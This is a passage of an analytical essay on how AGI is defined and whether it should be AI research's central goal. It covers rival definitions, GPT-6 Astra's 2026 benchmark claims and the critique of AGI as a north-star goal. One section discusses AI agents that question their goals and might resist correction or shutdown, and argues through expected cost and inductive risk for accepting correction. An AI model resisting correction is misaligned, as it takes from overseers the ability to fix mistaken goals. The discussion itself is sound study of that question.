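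A definition may also require a machine to have a body. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed requiring a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this mysterious, since physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones.

People also disagree about whether a machine has to work as humans do. The philosopher John Searle held that producing the right answers is not enough for a machine to have a mind, whereas Morris and colleagues look only at what a system can accomplish. In a footnote, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue on purely epistemic grounds that a definition should leave this open, because nobody knows yet whether a machine needs human-like processes to match human results, and experiments could settle the question. This limits their thesis, because it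 means evidence can resolve part of a dispute about definitions.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, wants systems that carry knowledge from one goal or setting to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says a machine doesn't need this kind of generality to match or surpass people. Bostrom also thinks firms, countries and humanity as a whole can be intelligent, while François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposes tests for individual systems. Testing individual systems still requires choosing a setting. Most benchmarks give a system a task to do alone, but the researcher Blair Attard-Frost would assess it among the people and other systems it works with.

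Morris and colleagues insist on measurable criteria for AGI, whereas Bostrom often uses the idea of humanity's combined intellect, which probably can't be measured. Insisting on measurement may not be harmless. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens observed that common measures help large institutions automate decisions, and that less powerful groups sometimes resist by arguing that something can't be measured.

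Defining AGI also means choosing which tasks a system must be able to do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already had the most important parts of AGI, although those models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers arithmetic and logic necessary for AGI.

Finally, unlike most other researchers, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues look for a counterpart of the general factor $g$ in the test results of machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain a pattern of scores, but can't rule out other explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which the abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them, so a general factor found in machines' scores might mostly reflect the size of the developer's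 budget.

### One scale for several jobs

Morris and colleagues present *Levels of AGI* as a common language for grading AI systems by the breadth of their abilities and by how well they perform compared with people. The grades are modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars and are meant to help people compare models, measure progress and assess risks. The scale looks neutral, like the metre, which people can use without believing it is special.

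Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that these jobs may need different scales. Suppose one model matches the average professional at nine tasks out of ten. Another does so at only two, but it beats every human at one of them, breaking into computer networks. The first model is further towards generality but the second is more dangerous, so a scale for tracking progress would rank them in the wrong order for a security agency. Ranking models by danger requires deciding which dangers matter most, and people disagree about that, for example over how to weigh possible human extinction against the harms AI already causes.

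Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Morris and colleagues reject this test because it might introduce "alignment risks", meaning risks from AI that pursues something other than what people intended. Avoiding those risks must therefore have been one of their aims, although they didn't list it at the start. They also want to include tasks that are hard to quantify, which fits badly with their insistence on measurable criteria.

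This shows that the levels aren't neutral, but not that people would be better off without them. A shared vocabulary can be worth having even if other terms would suit each purpose better. On risk, though, practice has moved in the direction Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately and expect that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. OpenAI rates the cybersecurity risk of its models on a scale that doesn't mention AGI.

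### A definition from human psychometrics

*A Definition of AGI* is a good test of the taxonomy because it came out a year later and is much more detailed than the definitions above. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

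| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's score of 57% depends heavily on how one combines its scores on the separate abilities. A company that only needs text might give 20% of the weight to each of the first four abilities and 10% each to working memory and retrieval, which would raise GPT-5's score to 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison would give GPT-5 a score of zero, because that is its score on its weakest ability.

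Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system scoring 90% overall with no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. The weights affect how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. They set the threshold at 100%, and a weighted average reaches 100% only when every ability with a nonzero weight does, so whether a system qualifies depends on which abilities are on the list.

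That list reflects several of the choices in the taxonomy. It leaves out physical skills, and the reason given is that the aim is to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. That reason is compelling only to someone who values the mental over the physical. The sample questions are in English and lean towards Western schooling, as Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge.

The list also requires more human-like processing than it seems to. If a model makes up for a weak memory by keeping huge amounts of text in view or by looking things up, Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that creates an illusion of generality. People who keep a diary because they forget things do much the same. An employer may not care where the memory is as long as the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the workarounds fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated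 context, but that is a prediction about performance that could be tested directly.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition.

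Huang had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That doesn't make the claim false. A bigger problem is that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026). If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about.

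Astra easily meets the loosest definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition roughly requires a system that can follow instructions across many topics, tasks and languages, and they thought the models of 2023 mostly met it. Astra would probably also pass Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, though the AGI Society bases this on evidence from earlier GPT models.

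Astra fails the coffee test because it has no body. It also appears to fail the definition in OpenAI's charter. Much paid work is physical, so Astra would have to outperform people at nearly all other work to meet that definition, and it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Those scores don't compare it with human workers, so they aren't decisive. But when Epoch AI tried Astra on the group's own work, none of the output was good enough to accept without revision.

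OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Astra has a much better case under that definition. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. Whether that makes it *generally* smarter depends on how much weight one gives to the things it does badly. No benchmark result would have persuaded Searle, and nobody has shown that Astra could earn the $100 billion in profit specified in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft.

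The taxonomy is most useful for asking what exactly is supposed to be intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Counting the adapter as part of the system therefore raises the score by 37 points. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming AGI on either score. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. Bostrom could credit such a result to a collective, but it is much weaker evidence about Astra alone.

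It is also unclear how Astra would score on *A Definition of AGI*. To reach 100%, it would need to be able to store long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability, and none of the headline results from Astra's launch measure it. Marcus, who helped write that definition, used a different standard to answer Huang. He and Miles Brundage had drawn up a list of ten tasks, of which an AI has to complete eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten are closer to superintelligence.

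Brockman's vaguer statement is easier to defend than Huang's. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This at least allows for many thresholds, although he had no survey of where people put them.

### Intelligence as a means to given ends

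None of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* is the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. This omission is common. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in their formula the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so that simple environments count for more. The rewards come with the environment. An agent gets the same credit for a given amount of reward whether it earned it by curing diseases or by making paperclips, and it gains nothing by asking whether the reward was worth having.

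Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the instrumentality thesis. They worry that it leads developers to build agents that optimize their designers' goals and can't question those goals. The alternative is to count judgment about goals as part of intelligence. Agents with that ability could decide whether the goals people gave them were worthwhile and, if not, "how or whether to resist". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the choice between subservient machines and machines that help determine what to pursue as a question of values.

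In a footnote they say that Bostrom calls the same view the orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom's thesis is about what minds are possible. It says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The instrumentality thesis is about what to call intelligent. The difference matters for Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. If intelligence includes good judgment about goals, this machine isn't very intelligent, even though it could outplan everyone who tried to switch it off.

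Replacing "intelligence" with "skill at planning" in Bostrom's claim would lose nothing that matters for safety. Refuting the claim would require showing that skilled planners inevitably come to care about the right things, and no redefinition can do that. But the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could still be right that definitions influence which of the possible machines developers build. Their evidence for this is thin, though. The instrumental view is widespread in the field, yet current language models can criticize a goal and refuse some requests.

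Questioning a goal, refusing to pursue it and resisting correction are different. The safety argument for machines that accept correction is mainly against resistance. Developers may give a machine bad goals by mistake, and a machine confident in those goals would resist the correction it needed. To an observer, that resistance could look just like principled dissent.

Suppose a machine and its operators disagree about a correction, and the machine is right with probability $p$. Resisting has the lower expected cost only if

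$$p\,C_{\text{accept}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{resist}}$$

where $C_{\text{accept}}$ is the cost of accepting a bad correction and $C_{\text{resist}}$ is the cost of resisting a good one. Even if the machine is right nine times out of ten, it should accept the correction whenever wrongly resisting would be more than nine times as costly as wrongly accepting. If wrongly resisting could mean that people lose control for good, the ratio may be far higher than nine. This is an argument from inductive risk, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves apply to definitions of AGI.

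Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Brockman likewise told Stratechery that human oversight and control must last forever.

A machine could accept correction and still be able to object. A nurse can refuse to take part in an operation without stopping the surgeon from performing it. A model could likewise explain why it thinks a goal is wrong, decline to pursue it, and still let people retrain it or shut it down. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues overlook this option when they present a choice between subservience and collaboration. It keeps much of what is attractive about dissent, with much less risk.

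It leaves open who should do the correcting. If a model accepts every correction from the company that owns it, the model's conduct depends on the company's. This dependence seems a better reason for concern than the definition of intelligence, and the paper's political proposals are most relevant to it.

### Who should decide

Like Attard-Frost, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues favour judging a system's intelligence in context, by how it performs among the people and institutions around it. They concede that this may make intelligence harder to measure and systems in different settings harder to compare.

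They also want the people whom AI affects to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth pursuing. Here they follow the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, who argue that when research on a thick concept such as well-being influences policy, it can't rest on the researchers' personal values alone, and everyone with a stake should help choose the values.

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li asked designers to document their values. By 2024 they thought that such transparency, though desirable, was not enough. Their evidence comes from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Ahmad Elabbar has studied. Developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers. Publishing the reasoning behind an emissions figure does little for people who lack the carbon accounting expertise to work out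 how a different choice would have changed it. The weights in *A Definition of AGI* pose a milder version of the problem. Anyone can read them, but readers have to redo the sums to discover that the 57% score could have been 80%.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest relying on elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, such as the one Ireland held on climate change, rather than holding a referendum on every technical question. Both let experts contribute without leaving the decision to them. Following John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, the researchers see democracy as a form of social intelligence, because it lets people argue about which goals are worthwhile and change course when a decision turns out badly.

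One objection is that participation is slow. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their test for AGI in October 2025 and abolished the replacement six months later, so an assembly that spent a year on the question would have missed both decisions. Another is that powerful groups can capture the process, since whoever organizes it chooses the participants and frames the question. As an example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Bina Agarwal's study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal, where women were the primary users of the forests. Some groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had work to do at home.

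Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the case to show why inclusion matters, and quote Anderson's view that the cure for democracy's ailments is more democracy. But that cure works only if the people left out can force a change. It is even harder to apply to a technology that may affect everyone, because no electorate covers the whole world.

The need for participation also depends on what a definition is for. Huang doesn't need to consult the public before posting about AGI. But if a law required government approval for every system above some threshold, the threshold would bind people who had no part in choosing it, and they would have a much stronger claim to be heard.

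## The case against AGI as the main goal of AI research

AGI is an odd target for a whole research field if people who use the term want different machines. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urge researchers to give up AGI as their north-star goal, a single aim that orients everyone's work.

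The paper has sixteen authors, from universities, Google, the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. Hancox-Li is third, after Blili-Hamelin and Christopher Graziul, who contributed equally. The paper doesn't specify who wrote which part, so its views can't be attributed to Hancox-Li alone. But some of it clearly builds on Hancox-Li's earlier work. The claim that intelligence is a value-laden concept comes from *Making Intelligence*, and the survey of conflicting definitions comes from *Unsocial Intelligence*. The worry about a field committing to one approach goes back to a 2022 paper by Hancox-Li and Nic Fishman. The criticism of how machine learning researchers run experiments comes mostly from other people.

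### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, which they say overlap.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an Illusion of Consensus, in which people use the same word and so fail to notice that they want different things. Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, imagines three people talking about AGI. One means OpenAI's o3 model with some tools, another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to contested concepts as such. Fairness also has incompatible mathematical definitions, but researchers widely acknowledge this and can argue about which one to use.

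Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a value-laden goal as purely technical. Their example is Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, in which any reward counts.

In a Goal Lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, without a good scientific, engineering or social reason. One example is chasing the top score on a popular benchmark. A high score brings reputation and money even if the test questions leaked into the training data and the model does much worse in real use.

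Normalized Exclusion means leaving people out of decisions about what to build. Journalists often repeat claims that AI can replace the experts in some field without asking any of those experts. Lack of money also excludes people. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of the largest companies, which gives the companies an advantage in setting the field's goals.

### Exploring and confirming

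In the trap called Supercharging Bad Science, vague goals lead to claims no experiment could refute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Nanyi Fei and colleagues took a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". They object that the everyday word makes the result sound like a finding about a human faculty, when nobody has shown that the model's ability corresponds to human imagination.

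They also think researchers confuse exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, with confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. Moritz Herrmann and colleagues argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory, but that researchers present them as confirming that a new method is better.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a team tries 20 variations on a training method, none of which makes any real difference. If each has a 5% chance of beating the old method by luck, and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of them wins is

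$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If the team reports only the winner, readers will think it tested one idea and found that it worked. Trying 20 variations is fine, as long as the team then tests the winner on fresh data and says how many it tried.

A vague goal also lets researchers decide what counts as success after seeing the results. If the hypothesis is that a method is "a step towards AGI", the team could count either better arithmetic or better conversation as confirmation. A hypothesis such as "this method will halve the errors on unseen tax forms" is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

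### Generality Debt

Programmers take on technical debt when they write quick, messy code that will take longer to fix later. By analogy, a research team takes on Generality Debt when it relies on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for.

This is easy to do because "general" has many meanings, of which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight. A system might be general because it does many tasks, because people could train it for any task, or because it handles data unlike anything in its training. It might accept many kinds of data, pursue many goals, take problems stated in a general language, or represent information internally in a general way. Some researchers also seem to call a system general when its performance surprises them.

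These meanings can conflict. Suppose one medical model reads X-rays, letters and blood tests but is reliable only at the hospital that trained it. Another reads only X-rays but works equally well at fifty hospitals. The first handles more kinds of data, while the second works better on unfamiliar data. A team that promises "a more general model" hasn't said which kind it will build, so nobody can check whether it succeeded. Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues note that most papers leave generality undefined even when their argument depends on it.

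Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres point out that this is hard to do for a system advertised as able to act in any environment. Broad benchmarks don't solve the problem. Michael Saxon and colleagues argue that a "holistic" benchmark is usually a collection of separate narrow tasks. Even if each task measures what it is supposed to, the collection may not match what users need.

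Deciding which kinds of generality are worth paying for is also an ethical question. If nobody discusses it, developers will settle it according to their own priorities.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider that debt can be worth taking on. A start-up may sensibly release rough code to find out what customers want before it pays for something better. The designers of the first general-purpose computers couldn't have listed all their uses. Postponing a decision does harm mainly when people start to rely on the system before the decision is made. A chatbot can safely have a lot of Generality Debt if people use it to draft emails, but not if patients use it to check drug doses. The paper would be more useful if it included a way to tell when the debt is too large.

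### Does talk of AGI make the problems worse?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that these problems exist and that talk of AGI makes them worse. They cite a large literature to support the first claim. But their conclusion depends on the second, since dropping AGI as a goal would achieve little if the problems were just as bad without it.

Their evidence for that is much weaker. Many of their examples have little to do with AGI. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested in expert systems, and people chase scores on all sorts of benchmarks. One of their examples of an inflated claim depends on the vagueness of "world model", not "AGI". They say that the "vast majority" of references to AGI fall into the Illusion of Consensus, but give no count.

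They mostly offer plausible mechanisms. A vague goal makes claims harder to refute, and leaving people out is worse when the aim is to build something for everyone. Pursuing AGI through sheer scale also concentrates research in a few rich companies. But competition between rich companies might have had the same effects even if nobody had ever used the term "AGI". A better test would compare similar papers from the same laboratories, some presented as progress towards AGI and some not, and count how many in each group stated in advance what result would prove them wrong.

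### ARC-AGI as a test case

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which began in 2019, provide some evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Chollet and his colleagues hoped the tests would encourage a wider range of approaches. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were "somewhat skeptical" because they expected such tests to become another leaderboard, with extra attention from journalists and marketers.

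ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unstated rules, came out in March 2026. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, all models from the biggest laboratories initially scored below 1%, though people found the games easy. By August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the official setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI objected that this setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and published a result from its own setup. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair, and it now reports both kinds of score.

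Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, up from GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, and 100% on the adapted setup, up from 99.9%.

OpenAI's marketing was much as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expected. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on that score.

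But the models also improved. The adapter can't explain a rise from 7.8% to 70.3% on the standard setup. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Keeping some games private makes it harder to memorize answers, but a laboratory could still train a model on thousands of games in the same style.

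It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other work. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests the ability to work out an unstated goal, yet Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what its user wants. This is a reviewer's judgment, based partly on other users' reactions, not a controlled study, but it fits ARC Prize's own warning that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the September result impressive but expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

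The test also did some of what Chollet hoped. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. GPT-6.2 Astra was tested under different conditions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Hardly anyone would call the winning entry AGI, but the competition paid small teams to try something other than a larger language model.

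In the same paragraph of its launch page, OpenAI also boasts of its FrontierMath result and of scoring 100% on ExploitBench. Neither test has "AGI" in its name, so companies evidently don't need the term to chase a score. But nobody would have announced the AGI era because of ExploitBench. In this case, the term seems to have affected what people concluded from the score more than how hard OpenAI tried to raise it.

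### Specific goals, many goals and more people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. They want researchers to state highly specific goals, so that outsiders don't assume a system does one thing when its developers were aiming at another. They recommend pluralism, pursuing many goals in many ways and spreading computing power more evenly among them. They also want users, data annotators, experts from other fields and people affected by AI to help choose the goals, partly because they think this leads to better research. In a footnote they accept that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for climate change, but they don't think a research field should assume it needs one.

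Much of the background to pluralism comes from *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022), which examines what happens when a field converges on one kind of model. Transformers were first used for translation, then spread to images, speech and protein structure, displacing the methods specialists had developed for each.

Scientists often have good reasons to value unification. The kinetic theory of gases explained several separate laws at once. Fishman and Hancox-Li doubt that transformers offer the same benefit. A model that handles both text and images may use shared mechanisms for both, or it may amount to several models stuck together, in which case understanding one part tells you little about the rest. Fishman and Hancox-Li also reject the idea that the field is converging on the design of the brain, since engineers adopted transformers because they worked, with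 no biological inspiration. They do accept one benefit, that researchers in different areas can now read each other's papers and borrow each other's techniques.

They weigh this against several drawbacks. One is path dependence, for which they give better evidence than *Making Intelligence* does. When researchers gave an older type of image network some of the design improvements that had accompanied transformers, the older network became competitive with transformers. Some of the transformers' lead had therefore come from engineering that other networks could also use.

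Convergence also makes results harder to check. Hancox-Li argued in 2020, in the context of explanations, that agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods aren't independent. Methods are less independent if every laboratory uses the same kind of model.

A further harm falls on people subject to automated decisions. If five employers use screening models that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and the errors are independent, all five reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If the employers share a single model, all five reject the same one in ten, although the error rate at each employer is unchanged. Fishman and Hancox-Li take this concern from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. It applies most clearly when organizations share a trained model, because two transformers trained on different data may reject different people.

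These arguments support a variety of methods, which is different from a variety of goals. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention AlphaFold, which uses a transformer for the single purpose of predicting protein structures. Researchers could also pursue AGI by many different methods. So the 2022 paper supports the case against AGI as a goal only indirectly.

The position paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, like the paper by Fishman and Hancox-Li, cites Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. Fishman and Hancox-Li add a useful warning from Patrick Grim and colleagues that this holds only in certain circumstances, and that real experts can do much better than a diverse group of non-experts. The position paper omits this warning.

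### Could a better definition save the goal?

A defender of AGI could agree that all six traps are real and propose a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps. They also say that Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, arguably reduce the Illusion of Consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks.

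The first of their three replies is that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with specific and plural goals. This is true, but it will persuade only readers who already accept the recommendations to make goals specific and plural.

Their second reply is that even a careful definition can't stop people from hearing "intelligence" and "general" and imagining a solution to almost everything. This is their best reply, and the announcements of September 2026 support it. ARC Prize had defined its terms and said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, but there was still talk of an AGI era.

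Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that if the field must have a general goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. But this is at least as vague as AGI, and almost everyone already claims to want it, including OpenAI, whose charter says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The researchers point out that there are established ways to find out whether a technology helps particular patients or customers. That is a good argument for specific goals, but it doesn't make the general one clearer. They would use democratic deliberation to address disagreements about what counts as a benefit.

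### Vague directions and general tools

A goal can guide people even if nobody knows its exact boundary. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. The driver can set off in the right direction without knowing exactly where the region begins. A contributor to the discussion of *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes a similar point using a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can agree to buy plane tickets before they agree on what to do there, but the details start to matter as the trip gets closer.

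A goal without a precise definition can guide research from far away, but it becomes less useful as researchers get closer. San Francisco and San Jose are both roughly west of Chicago, but from Oakland, one is west and the other is south-east. Toner thinks AI is now close enough for such differences to matter, because today's systems satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. A laboratory that wants a system with long-term memory now has different work to do from one that wants the largest profit. Toner therefore accepts that the term was once useful, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say.

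General-purpose models have also succeeded at specialist work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding across five targets. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

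The result counts against the view that general systems can't do a specialist's job. It counts less against pluralism, since the specialized models existed only because other researchers had pursued narrower goals. OpenAI also had to give its general model a specific task, with chosen targets and a laboratory test, before anyone could tell whether it worked. A company can also build general-purpose models because they are useful, without making AGI its goal.

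### Rejecting the goal without hiding the risks

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender go further than the position paper. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term "AGI" a vague label that helps technology executives attract money and avoid accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

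Blili-Hamelin and colleagues share the concern about money and power, but most of their argument is about research practice, and they accept that better accounts of AGI are possible. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words. That description looks much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Such advances do less to weaken the position paper, because a more capable machine doesn't make the meaning of "AGI" any clearer.

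Hanna and Bender treat the promise of abundance and the fear that a superintelligence will wipe out humanity as parts of the same myth. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that people project "utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto AGI to gain power and resources. A critic could reply that some laboratories are trying to build machines that outperform people at most work, and that the attempt may be dangerous whether or not they define AGI well. If researchers stopped talking about AGI, the public might find it harder to see what those laboratories were attempting.

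One can follow the position paper's recommendation not to adopt AGI as a goal and still report that OpenAI has adopted it. In *AGI*, Rowson (2026) rejects the goal partly because it is so risky, and argues that most of the world's major problems come from things like greed and bad incentives, which more intelligence might amplify.

More specific language can also make the dangers easier to discuss. Toner suggests naming important milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A regulator could look for signs of either without first deciding what counts as AGI.
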